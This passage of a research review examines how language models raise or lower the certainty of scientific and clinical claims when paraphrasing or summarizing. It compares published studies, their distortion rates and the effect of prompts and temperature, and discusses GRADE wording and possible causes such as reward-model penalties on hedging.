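The two groups of scientific sentences are equal in size, but the less certain group may have more room to change. In the examples that Belem and colleagues publish, the least certain sentences are much further from the middle of the ranking than the most certain ones. A model that pulled every sentence toward typical wording would then raise certainty more often than it lowered it, which could explain part of the imbalance.

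It cannot explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also raised the certainty of about 20% of the scientific sentences that were already the most confident. In one of these sentences, three in four participants "perceived" that alcohol advertisements broke at least one rule of the advertising code. Claude wrote that they "identified" the advertisements as violating the code, which implies that the participants were right.

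### A loose comparison with journalists

The same judge compared the scientific sentences with news sentences that people had written about the same findings. It detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of the human-written news sentences, compared with 44–75% of the models' news rewrites. This suggests that the models distort certainty more than journalists do, but the comparison favours the journalists in at least two ways.

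The dataset includes only news sentences whose content closely matches the paper's, so it excludes the reports that differed most from the paper. Nobody filtered the models' rewrites this way. Some of the human sentences may also be near copies of the original. Wührl and colleagues removed near copies when they used this dataset, but Belem and colleagues do not mention doing so.

The human rate also depends heavily on the method. Wührl and colleagues collected separate ratings, which differed in 60% of pairs from the same dataset, including tweets. Only the 23.9% is comparable with the models' rates, and Belem and colleagues describe it as a check on magnitude. They leave a proper test, in which journalists and models would get the same sentences and instructions, to future work.

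### Larger models

Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger models from three of the companies. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that raised certainty and the percentage that lowered it. The figures for decreases come from subtracting the increases from the total.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | Radiology paraphrase: raised | Radiology paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
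| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger models preserved certainty better in some cases. In news rewriting, the larger Claude models raised certainty much less often than the smallest one, while the Gemini models hardly differed. GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as GPT-5.4 nano in this task, but lowered it twice as often as it raised it. When paraphrasing radiology sentences, however, GPT-5.4 raised certainty almost six times as often as it lowered it. GPT-5.4 mini changed certainty least often in both tasks, but it was also the judge, so its measured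 rates may be too low.

### Whole abstracts and reports

People usually ask for summaries of texts longer than one sentence, so Belem and colleagues had the five original models paraphrase 500 abstracts from 2020 and summarize each in a single sentence. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge found in both texts. The rate was 2% to 5% for the complete findings sections of 800 X-ray reports.

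These rates are lower than those for single sentences, but they apply to each claim, and a document contains several. If a paraphrase contains five claims and each independently has a 20% chance of changing, there is a 67% chance that at least one changes. The rates also exclude claims that the model omitted, so a summary would not score worse for dropping the only sentence about a study's limitations.

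The changes in abstracts were more one-sided. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 21% of claims and lowered it for about 2%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was similar. Belem and colleagues report the highest ratio of increases to decreases, 12.3, for Llama 3.3, but this looks like a misprint, because their rates for that model give a ratio of about 3.5. The other ratios range from about 3 to 11. The judge's accuracy on abstracts is untested, so the direction of these results is more credible than their exact size.

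### Scope and certainty can move separately

Only Llama 3.3 appears in both studies. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, it broadened the scope of findings from 71 of 100 medical abstracts when given the simple prompt, the worst result of any model. In the other study, which used single scientific sentences, it raised and lowered certainty equally often. The tasks and sources differed, but the contrast fits the distinction between scope and certainty.

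Company rankings also differ between the two studies. Claude models stayed closest to the scope of their sources in the first study, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the highest distortion rates for news in the second. A good result on one of these tests therefore gives little assurance about the other kind of error.

### Evidence on newer models

Neither study covers models released since mid-2026, and there is little other evidence on models newer than those Peters and Chin-Yee tested. Grawitch tried their three prompts on their own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably get the same kinds of broadening. The test involved only one article, and Grawitch calls it anecdotal.

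*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) is more systematic but tests question answering rather than summarization. The researchers compared models' answers about papers on microbes and cancer with those of experts. In 75 answers each, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro distorted and invented nothing. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made 2 such errors and GPT-5 Nano made 7, some of which affected its assessment of how strong a paper's evidence was.

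The true error rate could be as high as about 4%, even with no errors in 75 answers. A specific question also indicates which details matter, while a request for a summary leaves the model to select them. Even with specific questions, about nine in ten answers from the two larger models left out something that the experts had included.

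## Clinical notes and medical evidence

Medical texts express two kinds of doubt. A radiologist who writes "possible pneumonia" is unsure about one patient, and a blood test or another scan may settle the question within a day. Reviewers who write that a drug "may reduce" heart attacks are unsure what a group of trials shows, and they may have to wait years for better ones. A model can delete either hedge. Deleting it from a clinical note could lead a doctor to treat a patient who needed another test, and deleting it from a review could mislead anyone considering the drug.

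### Diagnoses in handoff summaries and patient versions

Du and colleagues tested three models on their benchmark of clinical documents. For every document, each model wrote a brief handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language rewrite for the patient. The models did both tasks once with a basic prompt and once with a guarded prompt, which told them not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones.

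In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage with the basic prompt and the second is the percentage with the guarded prompt. The last two columns cover only the findings that the output still mentioned.

| Task and model | Still mentioned | Same level of certainty | Became definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 → 68 | 43 → 63 | 42 → 25 |
| Handoff, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 → 62 | 46 → 63 | 38 → 24 |
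| Handoff, gpt-oss-120b | 53 → 59 | 44 → 56 | 38 → 29 |
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 → 37 | 34 → 43 | 45 → 40 |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 → 48 | 39 → 46 | 43 → 37 |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 48 → 51 | 38 → 48 | 43 → 34 |

With the basic prompt, the models preserved the level of certainty in 34% to 46% of the findings they mentioned and turned about two in five into definite assertions. All three models did worse when writing for patients, who are less able than clinicians to notice errors.

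The models also left out about half or more of the findings. If omissions count as losses, the handoff summaries preserved both the finding and its certainty in about 23% of cases, and the patient versions in 11% to 18%. Omissions in the handoff summaries are not necessarily faults, because a brief summary of a long hospital note has to leave a lot out. They are more worrying in the patient versions, because the models were instructed to rewrite the text without changing its meaning. But some of the omissions in the patient versions are probably scoring errors. Abbreviations such as "PNA", for pneumonia, often lack the code that helps the scoring program match different names for the same condition, so a patient version that spelled out the word could be scored as omitting it.

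### Negations in the headline figure

About 35% of the findings in the benchmark (3,233) are plain negations such as "no pneumothorax", which express no doubt. Du and colleagues do not break down the rewriting results by level of certainty, even in their appendices, so readers cannot tell from the headline figure how many real hedges survived.

In Gemini's handoff summaries with the basic prompt, 46% of the retained findings kept their level. If the summaries retained negations as often as other findings, between 16% and 70% of the hedged findings kept theirs. The share is 16% if every retained negation kept its level and 70% if none did.

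For handoff summaries, the true figure is probably nearer the low end, because clinicians write "no pneumothorax" to each other and a model can copy it. The loss of real hedges would then be worse than the headline figure suggests. The patient versions are harder to judge, because the scoring program might count "you do not have pneumonia" as an assertion of pneumonia. If it did this with every negation, the errors would account for about 35 of the 43 to 45 percentage points scored as assertions. The patient versions could therefore look worse partly because of scoring errors.

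Errors in the benchmark probably lower the scores a little. If about 18% of its pairs are wrong, even a perfect summary might score as low as 82%. The best result, 63%, would then be somewhat less bad than it looks, but these errors could not explain scores in the thirties and forties.

These rates are also far higher than the 2% to 5% that Belem and colleagues found for complete X-ray findings. Much of the gap is probably because Du and colleagues scored only findings with a cue and favored documents with many different levels of certainty. Their results are therefore more useful for understanding what happens to hedges than for estimating how often a typical sentence changes.

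### Recognizing a hedge and keeping it

In a separate test, Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the certainty of one finding in each of 500 short extracts, 100 for each level of certainty. It chose the right level for 78% of them. It was most reliable on plain negations and least reliable on findings that were merely possible. When it ranked five findings by certainty, it got the whole order right 48% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing.

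Some of the model's errors may come from inconsistencies in the benchmark. In the paper's main list of cues, "suspicious for" marks a probable finding, but in the appendix it marks a possible one. The appendix also lists "could be" under two levels of certainty. A model could therefore lose marks for confusing levels that the researchers themselves did not separate consistently. But these inconsistencies cannot explain why so many hedges disappeared completely from the summaries.

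With the guarded prompt, the share of findings that kept their level rose by 7 to 19 percentage points. It is unclear how much of this came from the instruction about hedges, because the prompt also told the models to add nothing and to keep the original level of detail as closely as possible. All three models mentioned more findings with the guarded prompt, which suggests that they stayed closer to the source in general.

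Mentioning more findings also creates more opportunities for error. In Claude's handoff summaries, the guarded prompt cut definite assertions from 42% to 25% of the findings mentioned, but only from 23% to 17% of all findings in the source. In its patient versions, definite assertions stayed at 15% of all findings in the source. The guarded prompt is still worth using because it takes almost no extra effort, but a clinician who relies on these summaries would need to check any important diagnosis against the original note.

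### How GRADE puts certainty into words

Reviewers who combine the results of several trials often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, so the evidence about one drug can be strong for pain and weak for side effects. They lower the rating if the trials had flaws that could bias the results, if the results were imprecise or inconsistent, if the trials did not directly address the question, or if some results probably went unpublished.

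*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) provides standard wording for each level of certainty, so that readers can tell how certain a finding is from the sentence alone. The table applies this wording to an invented finding about vitamin D and shows what happens when a summary omits the qualifier.

| Certainty | Standard wording | Without the qualifier | Certainty now implied |
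|---|---|---|---|
| High | Vitamin D reduces falls | No qualifier to omit | High |
| Moderate | Vitamin D probably reduces falls | Vitamin D reduces falls | High |
| Low | Vitamin D may reduce falls | Vitamin D reduces falls | High |
| Very low | Vitamin D may reduce falls, but the evidence is very uncertain | Vitamin D may reduce falls | Low |

Deleting "probably" raises the stated certainty by one level, and deleting "may" raises it by two. Replacing "may" with "probably" turns low certainty into moderate, even though it looks like a harmless change of style. Other words in the standard sentences indicate the size of the effect. Dropping "slightly" from "reduces falls slightly" keeps the certainty the same but turns a small effect into a moderate one.

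Santesso and colleagues give an example from a review of whether free cataract surgery leads more people to have the operation. Uptake was 1.94 times as high when patients paid no fee, but the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.14 to 3.31, and the evidence was also indirect. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low. In GRADE wording, waiving fees "may" increase uptake. A summary that says waiving fees nearly doubles uptake reports the main number correctly but misleads the reader by omitting the low certainty.

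Medical evidence is rarely certain enough to state without a qualifier. In *Certainty of evidence in Cochrane systematic reviews over 15 years*, Starck and Boutron collected 60,000 certainty ratings from 6,300 reviews by Cochrane, an international organization that assesses evidence on health care. Only 7% of the ratings were high. A model that removed every qualifier from these findings would overstate about 93% of them.

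For some treatments, a summary that leaves out certainty ratings would overstate every finding. Pacheco, Rêgo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, examined 102 systematic reviews and found no high-certainty evidence for any condition. The evidence of benefit was of low to moderate certainty for several conditions, including chronic non-cancer pain and nausea after chemotherapy. Writing "Cannabis relieves nausea after chemotherapy" without qualification would imply high certainty, at least one level above what the evidence supports.

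### Judging the evidence without a grade

A model that summarizes a review can copy the reviewers' rating of the evidence, but a model given only the trials has to judge the evidence itself. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. The models received the abstracts or full texts of the relevant trials and had to answer that an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment, that the effect was uncertain, or that there was too little data.

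The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions. Models did worst when the reviewers considered the effect uncertain, and often chose a firmer answer that seemed plausible. Models also agreed with the reviewers less often when the certainty of the evidence was lower. A more detailed prompt with instructions to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove this pattern.

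Part of the difficulty may come from the material the models were given. Polzak and colleagues had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, and an abstract may not mention the flaws that made the reviewers doubtful. Their evidence that models follow the trials too readily also has a weakness, because they used DeepSeek V3, one of the models tested, to decide which answer each trial supported. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every trial supported the reviewers' answer but only 41% of the time when none did, and this contrast partly reflects the model's consistency with its own judgments of the trials. The low scores on uncertain effects do not have this problem, although newer models may do better.

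*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether 22 open-weight models could state the evidence grade of short medical claims. Their answers were no better than chance. A simple statistical classifier that used the models' internal activity did considerably better, though it relied largely on the wording of the claims and did not work across different topics or grading systems.

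This finding makes the models look worse than they are. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 came from single trials in one database, and their grades depended on how each trial's score for risk of bias ranked against the others. Nobody could be expected to infer such a grade from a sentence about the trial's result. Still, if a summary omits the grade, asking a model about the remaining claim is unlikely to recover it.

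Gordon Guyatt, one of the researchers behind GRADE, is cautious about using AI to produce its ratings. In *GRADE Meets AI* (2026), he writes that none of the current tools for reviewing evidence, including those that rate certainty, is user-friendly, trustworthy or affordable enough for widespread use.

### Plain-language summaries of Cochrane reviews

Many people will never see a reviewer's rating. Cochrane reports that fewer users now click through to full web pages, relying instead on summaries from search engines and AI assistants. Cochrane also publishes a plain-language summary with each review, so researchers can compare models' summaries with human-written ones.

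In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) had ChatGPT-4o write summaries of 18 reviews from their abstracts. Eleven laypeople and two Cochrane editors rated these and the published human-written summaries without knowing who had written them. They considered ChatGPT's summaries good enough to submit in 64% of their assessments, compared with 36% for the human ones. They also gave ChatGPT's summaries higher scores for information, readability and level of detail.

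The study did not measure whether summaries conveyed the certainty of the evidence. The closest measure came from a checklist that only the two editors used, on which they rated whether a summary adequately described the limitations of the evidence. ChatGPT's summaries met this criterion in 23 of 36 assessments and the human summaries in 13. This is encouraging, but the checklist did not compare the wording of each finding with its GRADE level, so a summary could mention small or flawed trials in one paragraph and still state in another that the treatment works.

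The comparison also gave ChatGPT some advantages. The researchers based its prompt on Cochrane's guidance, which the human authors may not have followed, and revised it after early versions led to invented content, omissions and changes in meaning. The two editors also co-authored the study. The trial is reasonable evidence that a careful prompt can produce a summary people like, and that human summaries are a weak standard for judging how well limitations are described.

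In *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025) used three prompts to have ChatGPT-4 rewrite the abstracts of 275 Cochrane reviews on cancer treatment. They classified each new summary as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear. None of the prompts changed the classification, even though the new summaries were much easier to read than the published ones.

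This is the best evidence here that a model can simplify a review without changing its overall conclusion, but the categories are too broad to show that GRADE levels were preserved. Moderate-certainty and high-certainty evidence both count as conclusive, so changing "probably reduces" to "reduces" would not change the category. A change from "very uncertain" to "may reduce" could also go undetected, because both are inconclusive. The new summaries did sound more self-assured, scoring between 67 and 80 for words associated with confidence and status, compared with 50 for the published summaries. But that score covers the whole text and does not show that any particular finding was stated with more certainty.

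It is also surprising that none of the 825 rewrites changed a summary's classification. In *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues (2026) had experts sort 213 summaries into the same three groups, and the experts agreed only moderately (Cohen's κ = 0.57). With that much disagreement, classifying the same texts twice would produce some apparent changes. Šuto Pavičić and colleagues report much better agreement in their own check of a tenth of the summaries, but the original classification may still have influenced the person who judged the new versions.

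Mijatović and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could classify the summaries. It agreed with the experts' final decision on 74% of them, whereas labelling every summary "inconclusive" would have been right 52% of the time. Two smaller models that the researchers had trained for the task did worse than that simple rule. Even the experts had trouble with phrases such as "may help" and "probably works". An automatic check like this might help editors find summaries with unclear conclusions, but it is too crude to detect the loss of one GRADE level.

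Some research on uncertainty in medical summaries measures the model's uncertainty about its word choices. In *Towards Trustworthy Summarization of Cardiovascular Articles*, Partalidou, Passali and colleagues (2025) estimated this uncertainty for each word or part of a word as models generated it. A model can assign a very high probability to "reduces" when the source says "may reduce", so a low uncertainty score does not mean that the summary kept the uncertainty in the source.

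None of these studies compared the GRADE level of each finding in a review with the level implied by a model's summary. The standard wording should make this fairly easy to test. Researchers could select findings at all four levels, ask models for summaries, and count how many findings moved up or down a level or were left out. So far, there is good evidence that models can write clear summaries of reviews, but little about how well they preserve the certainty of individual findings.

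### Too much hedging for patients

Too many hedges can also make a summary less informative for patients. If every treatment "may possibly" help, readers cannot tell which treatments probably work and which have hardly any evidence behind them. In the survey by Santesso and colleagues, mostly of specialists in research methods, 45% to 50% of respondents rejected sentences that used several qualifiers at once to describe a small effect. Some respondents also complained that "may" was vague because it could mean "may or may not".

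Human authors have had trouble stating conclusions clearly for years. Of 4,405 Cochrane summaries published up to 2019, experts classified 63% as unclear, according to Mijatović and colleagues. Some of those reviews had found no suitable trials, so a clear conclusion was impossible, but others gave no opinion or expressed one badly. A model that faithfully copied such a summary would be unclear too.

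There is little evidence so far that instructions to preserve doubt make models hedge too much. In tests by Du and colleagues, about 2% of findings or fewer became less certain with each prompt. However, the benchmark could not detect doubt that a model added to a firm diagnosis, the error most likely to worry a patient for no reason.

A separate plain statement about the evidence may work better than more hedges. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports on two randomized trials in which adults read about whether wearing glasses reduces the risk of COVID. Those who saw an explicit plain-language statement had about twice the odds of recognizing that not enough was known to be sure. The benefit appeared in the American trial but not in the Norwegian one, so it may not hold everywhere. The result for GRADE wording was inconclusive. A summary that preserves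 "may" is faithful to the review, but many patients will probably also need a sentence on how much is known.

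## Why models strengthen claims, and what instructions change

Nobody has established why most language models strengthen claims more often than they weaken them. The candidate causes are limited space, the conventions of certain genres, the model's own assessment of the claim, training on human preferences, and a failure to recognize hedges. Several could operate at once, and existing tests are better at showing that one cause is insufficient than at measuring how much each contributes.

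### Shortening

Models tend to sound more certain when they write less. Belem and colleagues analysed the rewrites of scientific sentences with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while allowing for others. The more a rewrite shortened its source, the more likely it was to raise certainty. But even after allowing for length, similarity of meaning and differences between models, they found that news rewriting raised certainty more often than paraphrasing did. If the regression was logistic, the usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome, its estimate of 0.74 means the news prompt about doubled the odds of an increase in certainty.

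Rewrites within one word of their source's length support the same conclusion, since about half of several models' news rewrites of that length still sounded more certain than the source. However, the models chose those lengths themselves. A rewrite can also drop "may" and add "researchers", so a matching word count doesn't rule out that the hedge was cut to make room for something else.

When Du and colleagues tested models on clinical texts, the brief handoff summaries lost slightly fewer hedges than the patient versions, although scoring errors may account for the difference. If lack of room were the main reason models drop hedges, the handoff summaries should have lost more.

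### Habits of genre

Human science news often removes hedges, so a model that has learned from it may remove them too. Every model produced more distortion with the news prompt than with plain paraphrasing, by 5 to 27 percentage points. The gap was widest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which often used stock openings from science journalism.

Genre cannot be the whole explanation, because paraphrases with no journalistic framing also gained certainty. Belem and colleagues asked models to paraphrase whole abstracts in an academic tone and at roughly the original length. Academic writers normally hedge, so a model that imitated the genre should have kept the hedges or even added some. The changes in abstracts were still strongly skewed toward greater certainty, although the published rates combine these paraphrases with one-sentence summaries.

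The wording of the prompts may also explain part of the gap between science and radiology. Belem and colleagues suggest that models distort scientific sentences more because similar claims appeared in their training data, and the models fall back on familiar phrasing. But the prompt for scientific sentences, unlike the one for single radiology sentences, told models to avoid copying phrases from the source. A model that cannot reuse "suggests" has to replace it, and few alternatives have exactly the same strength. However, forced rewording would weaken some claims and strengthen others, so it cannot explain why strengthening is more common.

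### The model's own opinion

Models do not seem to strengthen claims because they treat them as true. Belem and colleagues asked models about each scientific claim and combined the stance and confidence of the answer into a single score. They then compared the scores with the direction and size of the changes in certainty. A positive correlation would have supported this explanation, but the correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and in the wrong direction.

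A small effect is still possible, because errors by the judge would obscure any correlation and a model's stated opinion may differ from whatever influences its wording. But the radiology results give another reason to doubt the effect. A model has no prior information about an unknown patient's lungs, yet most models strengthened sentences about them more often than they weakened them.

### Training on human preferences

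Developers usually adjust a language model to give answers that people rate highly. They often use a reward model, a second model that learns to predict these ratings and scores the language model's answers during training. If raters give hedged answers lower ratings, the language model may learn to leave hedges out, even when it is summarizing a text whose author expressed doubt.

Zhou and colleagues reported early evidence for this in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). According to Belem and colleagues, the study compared how models from different stages of training answered questions, and found a preference for words that strengthen certainty only after training on human feedback. Reward models and human raters also penalized expressions of uncertainty.

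The penalty for hedging persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark, by comparing their scores for plain answers with their scores for the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A sensible reward model would rank plain correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and plain wrong ones. All five tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a related finding that reward models gave identical answers higher scores when a higher confidence rating followed them.

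These results may not carry over to summarization. The hedges that Fein and colleagues added express a model's doubt about its own answer, whereas a "may" in a summary is part of what the source claims. A reward model that checked the summary against its source could give a higher score for keeping the "may". Fein and colleagues also did not train any language model on these scores, so they did not show that the penalty changes what a model writes.

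Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training for helpfulness could make models overgeneralize, but their evidence is indirect. Most of the newer models they tested overgeneralized more than the older ones. They also point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which did better than most of the newer models, was still a research preview. Its preview status is weak support, because a preview can have had as much preference training as a finished product.

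Other findings complicate this account. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models favour vague statements more than people do. This bias might lead models to make generic claims and leave out numbers, but it does not look like a simple preference for firm claims. Some users also want more hedges. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians edited AI-drafted notes. Of the 62,811 passages they replaced, 5,088 contained a hedge before the edit and 6,756 did afterwards. Clinicians responsible for a patient's record may value hedges more than people who rate chatbot answers, so the training data may represent such users poorly.

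Language models that act as judges are inconsistent too. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that three models gave confidently worded versions of papers lower review scores after a program added hedges. But Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found that two AI reviewers lowered their scores when another model deleted qualifications from rewritten paragraphs. One possible reason is that AI judges penalize hedging words, which the first test inserted by rule, but reward the parts of sentences that question or limit a claim, which the second test removed.

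Some models weaken claims, which is the strongest objection to the idea that preference training pushes models toward certainty. Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it, and GPT-5.4 did the same when it rewrote news. If preference training has this effect, it must depend heavily on the model and the task.

### Recognizing hedges

A model can lose a hedge even when it reads it correctly. In tests by Du and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified the certainty of 78% of findings, but its basic handoff summaries preserved the certainty of only 46% of those findings. Having to handle several findings at once does not seem to explain the gap, because the model's accuracy was 80% to 82% when it classified two to five together.

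The errors in the classification test also differ from those in the summaries. In the test, the model had most trouble telling neighbouring levels apart, such as "possible" and "probable". In Gemini's handoff summaries, 38% of the findings became definite, and only 5% moved part of the way toward certainty. We would expect misreading to produce many slightly stronger hedges, so it is probably not the main problem in summaries.

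Du and colleagues suggest that models lose uncertainty less because they fail to recognize it than because they put brevity and fluency first. This is plausible, but their classification prompt defined the five levels and asked the model to find the words that signalled uncertainty. A model may recognize a hedge when a prompt directs it to look for one and still make little use of it when writing a summary. Instructions for summarizing can provide some of the same direction, so their effects are useful evidence about the cause.

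### Instructions to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. Together, these cut the average share of scientific paraphrases with changed certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. In news rewriting, the share fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

Most of the improvement came from fewer increases in certainty. In paraphrasing, increases fell from 26.7% to 19.4% of rewrites, while decreases fell only from about 24% to 21%. The first two instructions lowered the rate of increases by about 2 percentage points, and the instruction about certainty lowered it by another 5. In news rewriting, increases fell by almost half, from 39.7% to roughly 20%, while decreases fell by only a few points, also to roughly 20%.

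Models seem to strengthen claims more often than they weaken them by default, rather than from an inability to keep hedges, because a short instruction can largely remove the imbalance. Both genre habits and preference training could produce such a default. The remaining changes go both ways, as they would if models were choosing near-synonyms of slightly different strength. The paraphrasing prompt still told them to avoid copying phrases, which made it harder to keep the original "may". Some of the remaining changes are probably errors by the judge.

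Balanced errors are better than a consistent bias for someone who reads hundreds of summaries, but they offer little benefit to someone who reads only one. The guarded clinical prompt also helped only partly, because it preserved some hedges but many were still lost.

### Requests for accuracy

A general request for accuracy can make summaries worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with two longer prompts. One told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the other told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Of the 100 medical abstracts they used, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did under each prompt.

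| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Overall, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the plain request. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 3.3, and the models varied widely. DeepSeek produced almost twice as many generalized conclusions with the accuracy prompt, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced fewer. The step-by-step prompt had no significant overall effect.

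Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the prompt caused something like "ironic rebound", in which people who try not to think of something think of it more. Summary length may explain the result instead. A summary counted as generalized if it contained even one broad claim, so a longer summary had more chances to qualify. If the accuracy prompt led models to include more results, more summaries could count as generalized without any sentence becoming less faithful. The study's regression did not control for summary length.

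Other tests of similar instructions did not show the same harm. In tests by Belem and colleagues, telling models not to hallucinate slightly reduced increases in certainty. Asking newer GPT models for accuracy can even lead them to weaken claims. Liao and colleagues had models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked only to polish the paragraphs, the models added no more unsupported qualifications than the authors had used. GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph as when asked for one that would hold up under peer review. With the peer-review prompt, it softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none.

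Many of GPT-6 Astra's retractions were justified. Two doctoral students compared a sample with the full papers. When both considered a claim overstated or contradicted, they judged the change to it warranted, but they found most of the added qualifications redundant. Revision also differs from summarization because the author can see and reject the changes. A summary that made the same corrections without saying so would misreport the paper.

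These results can all be right. Peters and Chin-Yee measured scope in models from 2025 and earlier, and note that the overgeneralized claims often contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". A request for accuracy could therefore make a model's claims both broader and more cautious. Prompts should name what the model needs to keep, such as the past tense, the number of patients or the word "may", because "be accurate" does not specify any of these.

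### The conflict over temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7, and they recommend zero for important summaries. Belem and colleagues, however, found that lowering the temperature from 1 to zero increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model. Most of the additional changes made claims sound more certain.

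The studies differ in almost every other respect.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1 |
| Task | Summaries of abstracts | Paraphrases and news rewrites of single sentences |
| Measure | Any generalized conclusion | Any change in certainty |
| Models | Probably only older ones at zero | Five models tested in 2026 |

The first result is also based on only 400 summaries generated at temperature zero. Peters and Chin-Yee's published counts for newer models come from a temperature of 0.7 or from chat websites, so they probably tested temperature zero only on older models.

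The conflict may disappear if low temperature makes a model more likely to use whatever wording is already most probable for the task, though this is conjecture. In a plain summary of an abstract, the most probable wording may stay close to the source, including its past tense, and a higher temperature would then make the model depart from it more often. A prompt that forbids copying or asks for journalism makes the source's wording less probable. The most probable wording may then be a confident stock phrase, which a higher temperature would sometimes replace with something more cautious. Alternatively, temperature may affect scope and certainty differently, or affect older and newer models differently.

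Someone could easily test these explanations by running the same models on both tasks at several temperatures and scoring every output for scope and certainty. Until then, a temperature of zero is sensible for getting repeatable results, but it can't be relied on to preserve hedges.

### Training a model to preserve certainty

No one appears to have published a test of a method for training models to preserve a source's certainty. Belem and colleagues propose training on rewrites that preserve certainty, or penalizing changes in certainty during preference training, but they tested neither. They also suggest having a second model reject rewrites that alter the source's certainty, which would require no retraining. Du and colleagues leave training to future work.

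The closest methods are not designed to preserve a source's uncertainty in a summary. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports that training on automatic measures of factual consistency made summaries more factual, but those measures do not test whether a summary is as certain as its source. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) is about how models express doubt about their own answers.

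Fein and colleagues estimated which direction in a reward model's internal activity distinguishes hedged answers from plain ones, then removed that direction before the model calculated its score. This reduced the penalty on hedges in all five reward models they tested, and the models' average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. A language model trained with the corrected scores might keep more of a source's hedges, but it might also add hedges where the source has none.

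### An experiment to separate the causes

A useful experiment would start with an open model that has released versions from before and after preference training. Researchers would write pairs of findings that differ only in a hedge, and would invent the findings so that they could not appear in any version's training data. Each version would rewrite every finding as a paraphrase, a news item and a clinical note, at fixed lengths shorter than, equal to and longer than the source. The earliest version may not follow instructions reliably, so all versions should receive the same worked examples.

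If models strengthen claims more often than they weaken them mainly because they are shortening the text, the imbalance should disappear when the rewrite has ample room. If genre matters most, the imbalance should vary with the type of text and appear even before preference training. If it first appears after preference training, that would suggest the ratings used in that training are the cause. Each version of the model should also classify the hedges in a separate session, to show whether it loses mainly the ones it misreads.

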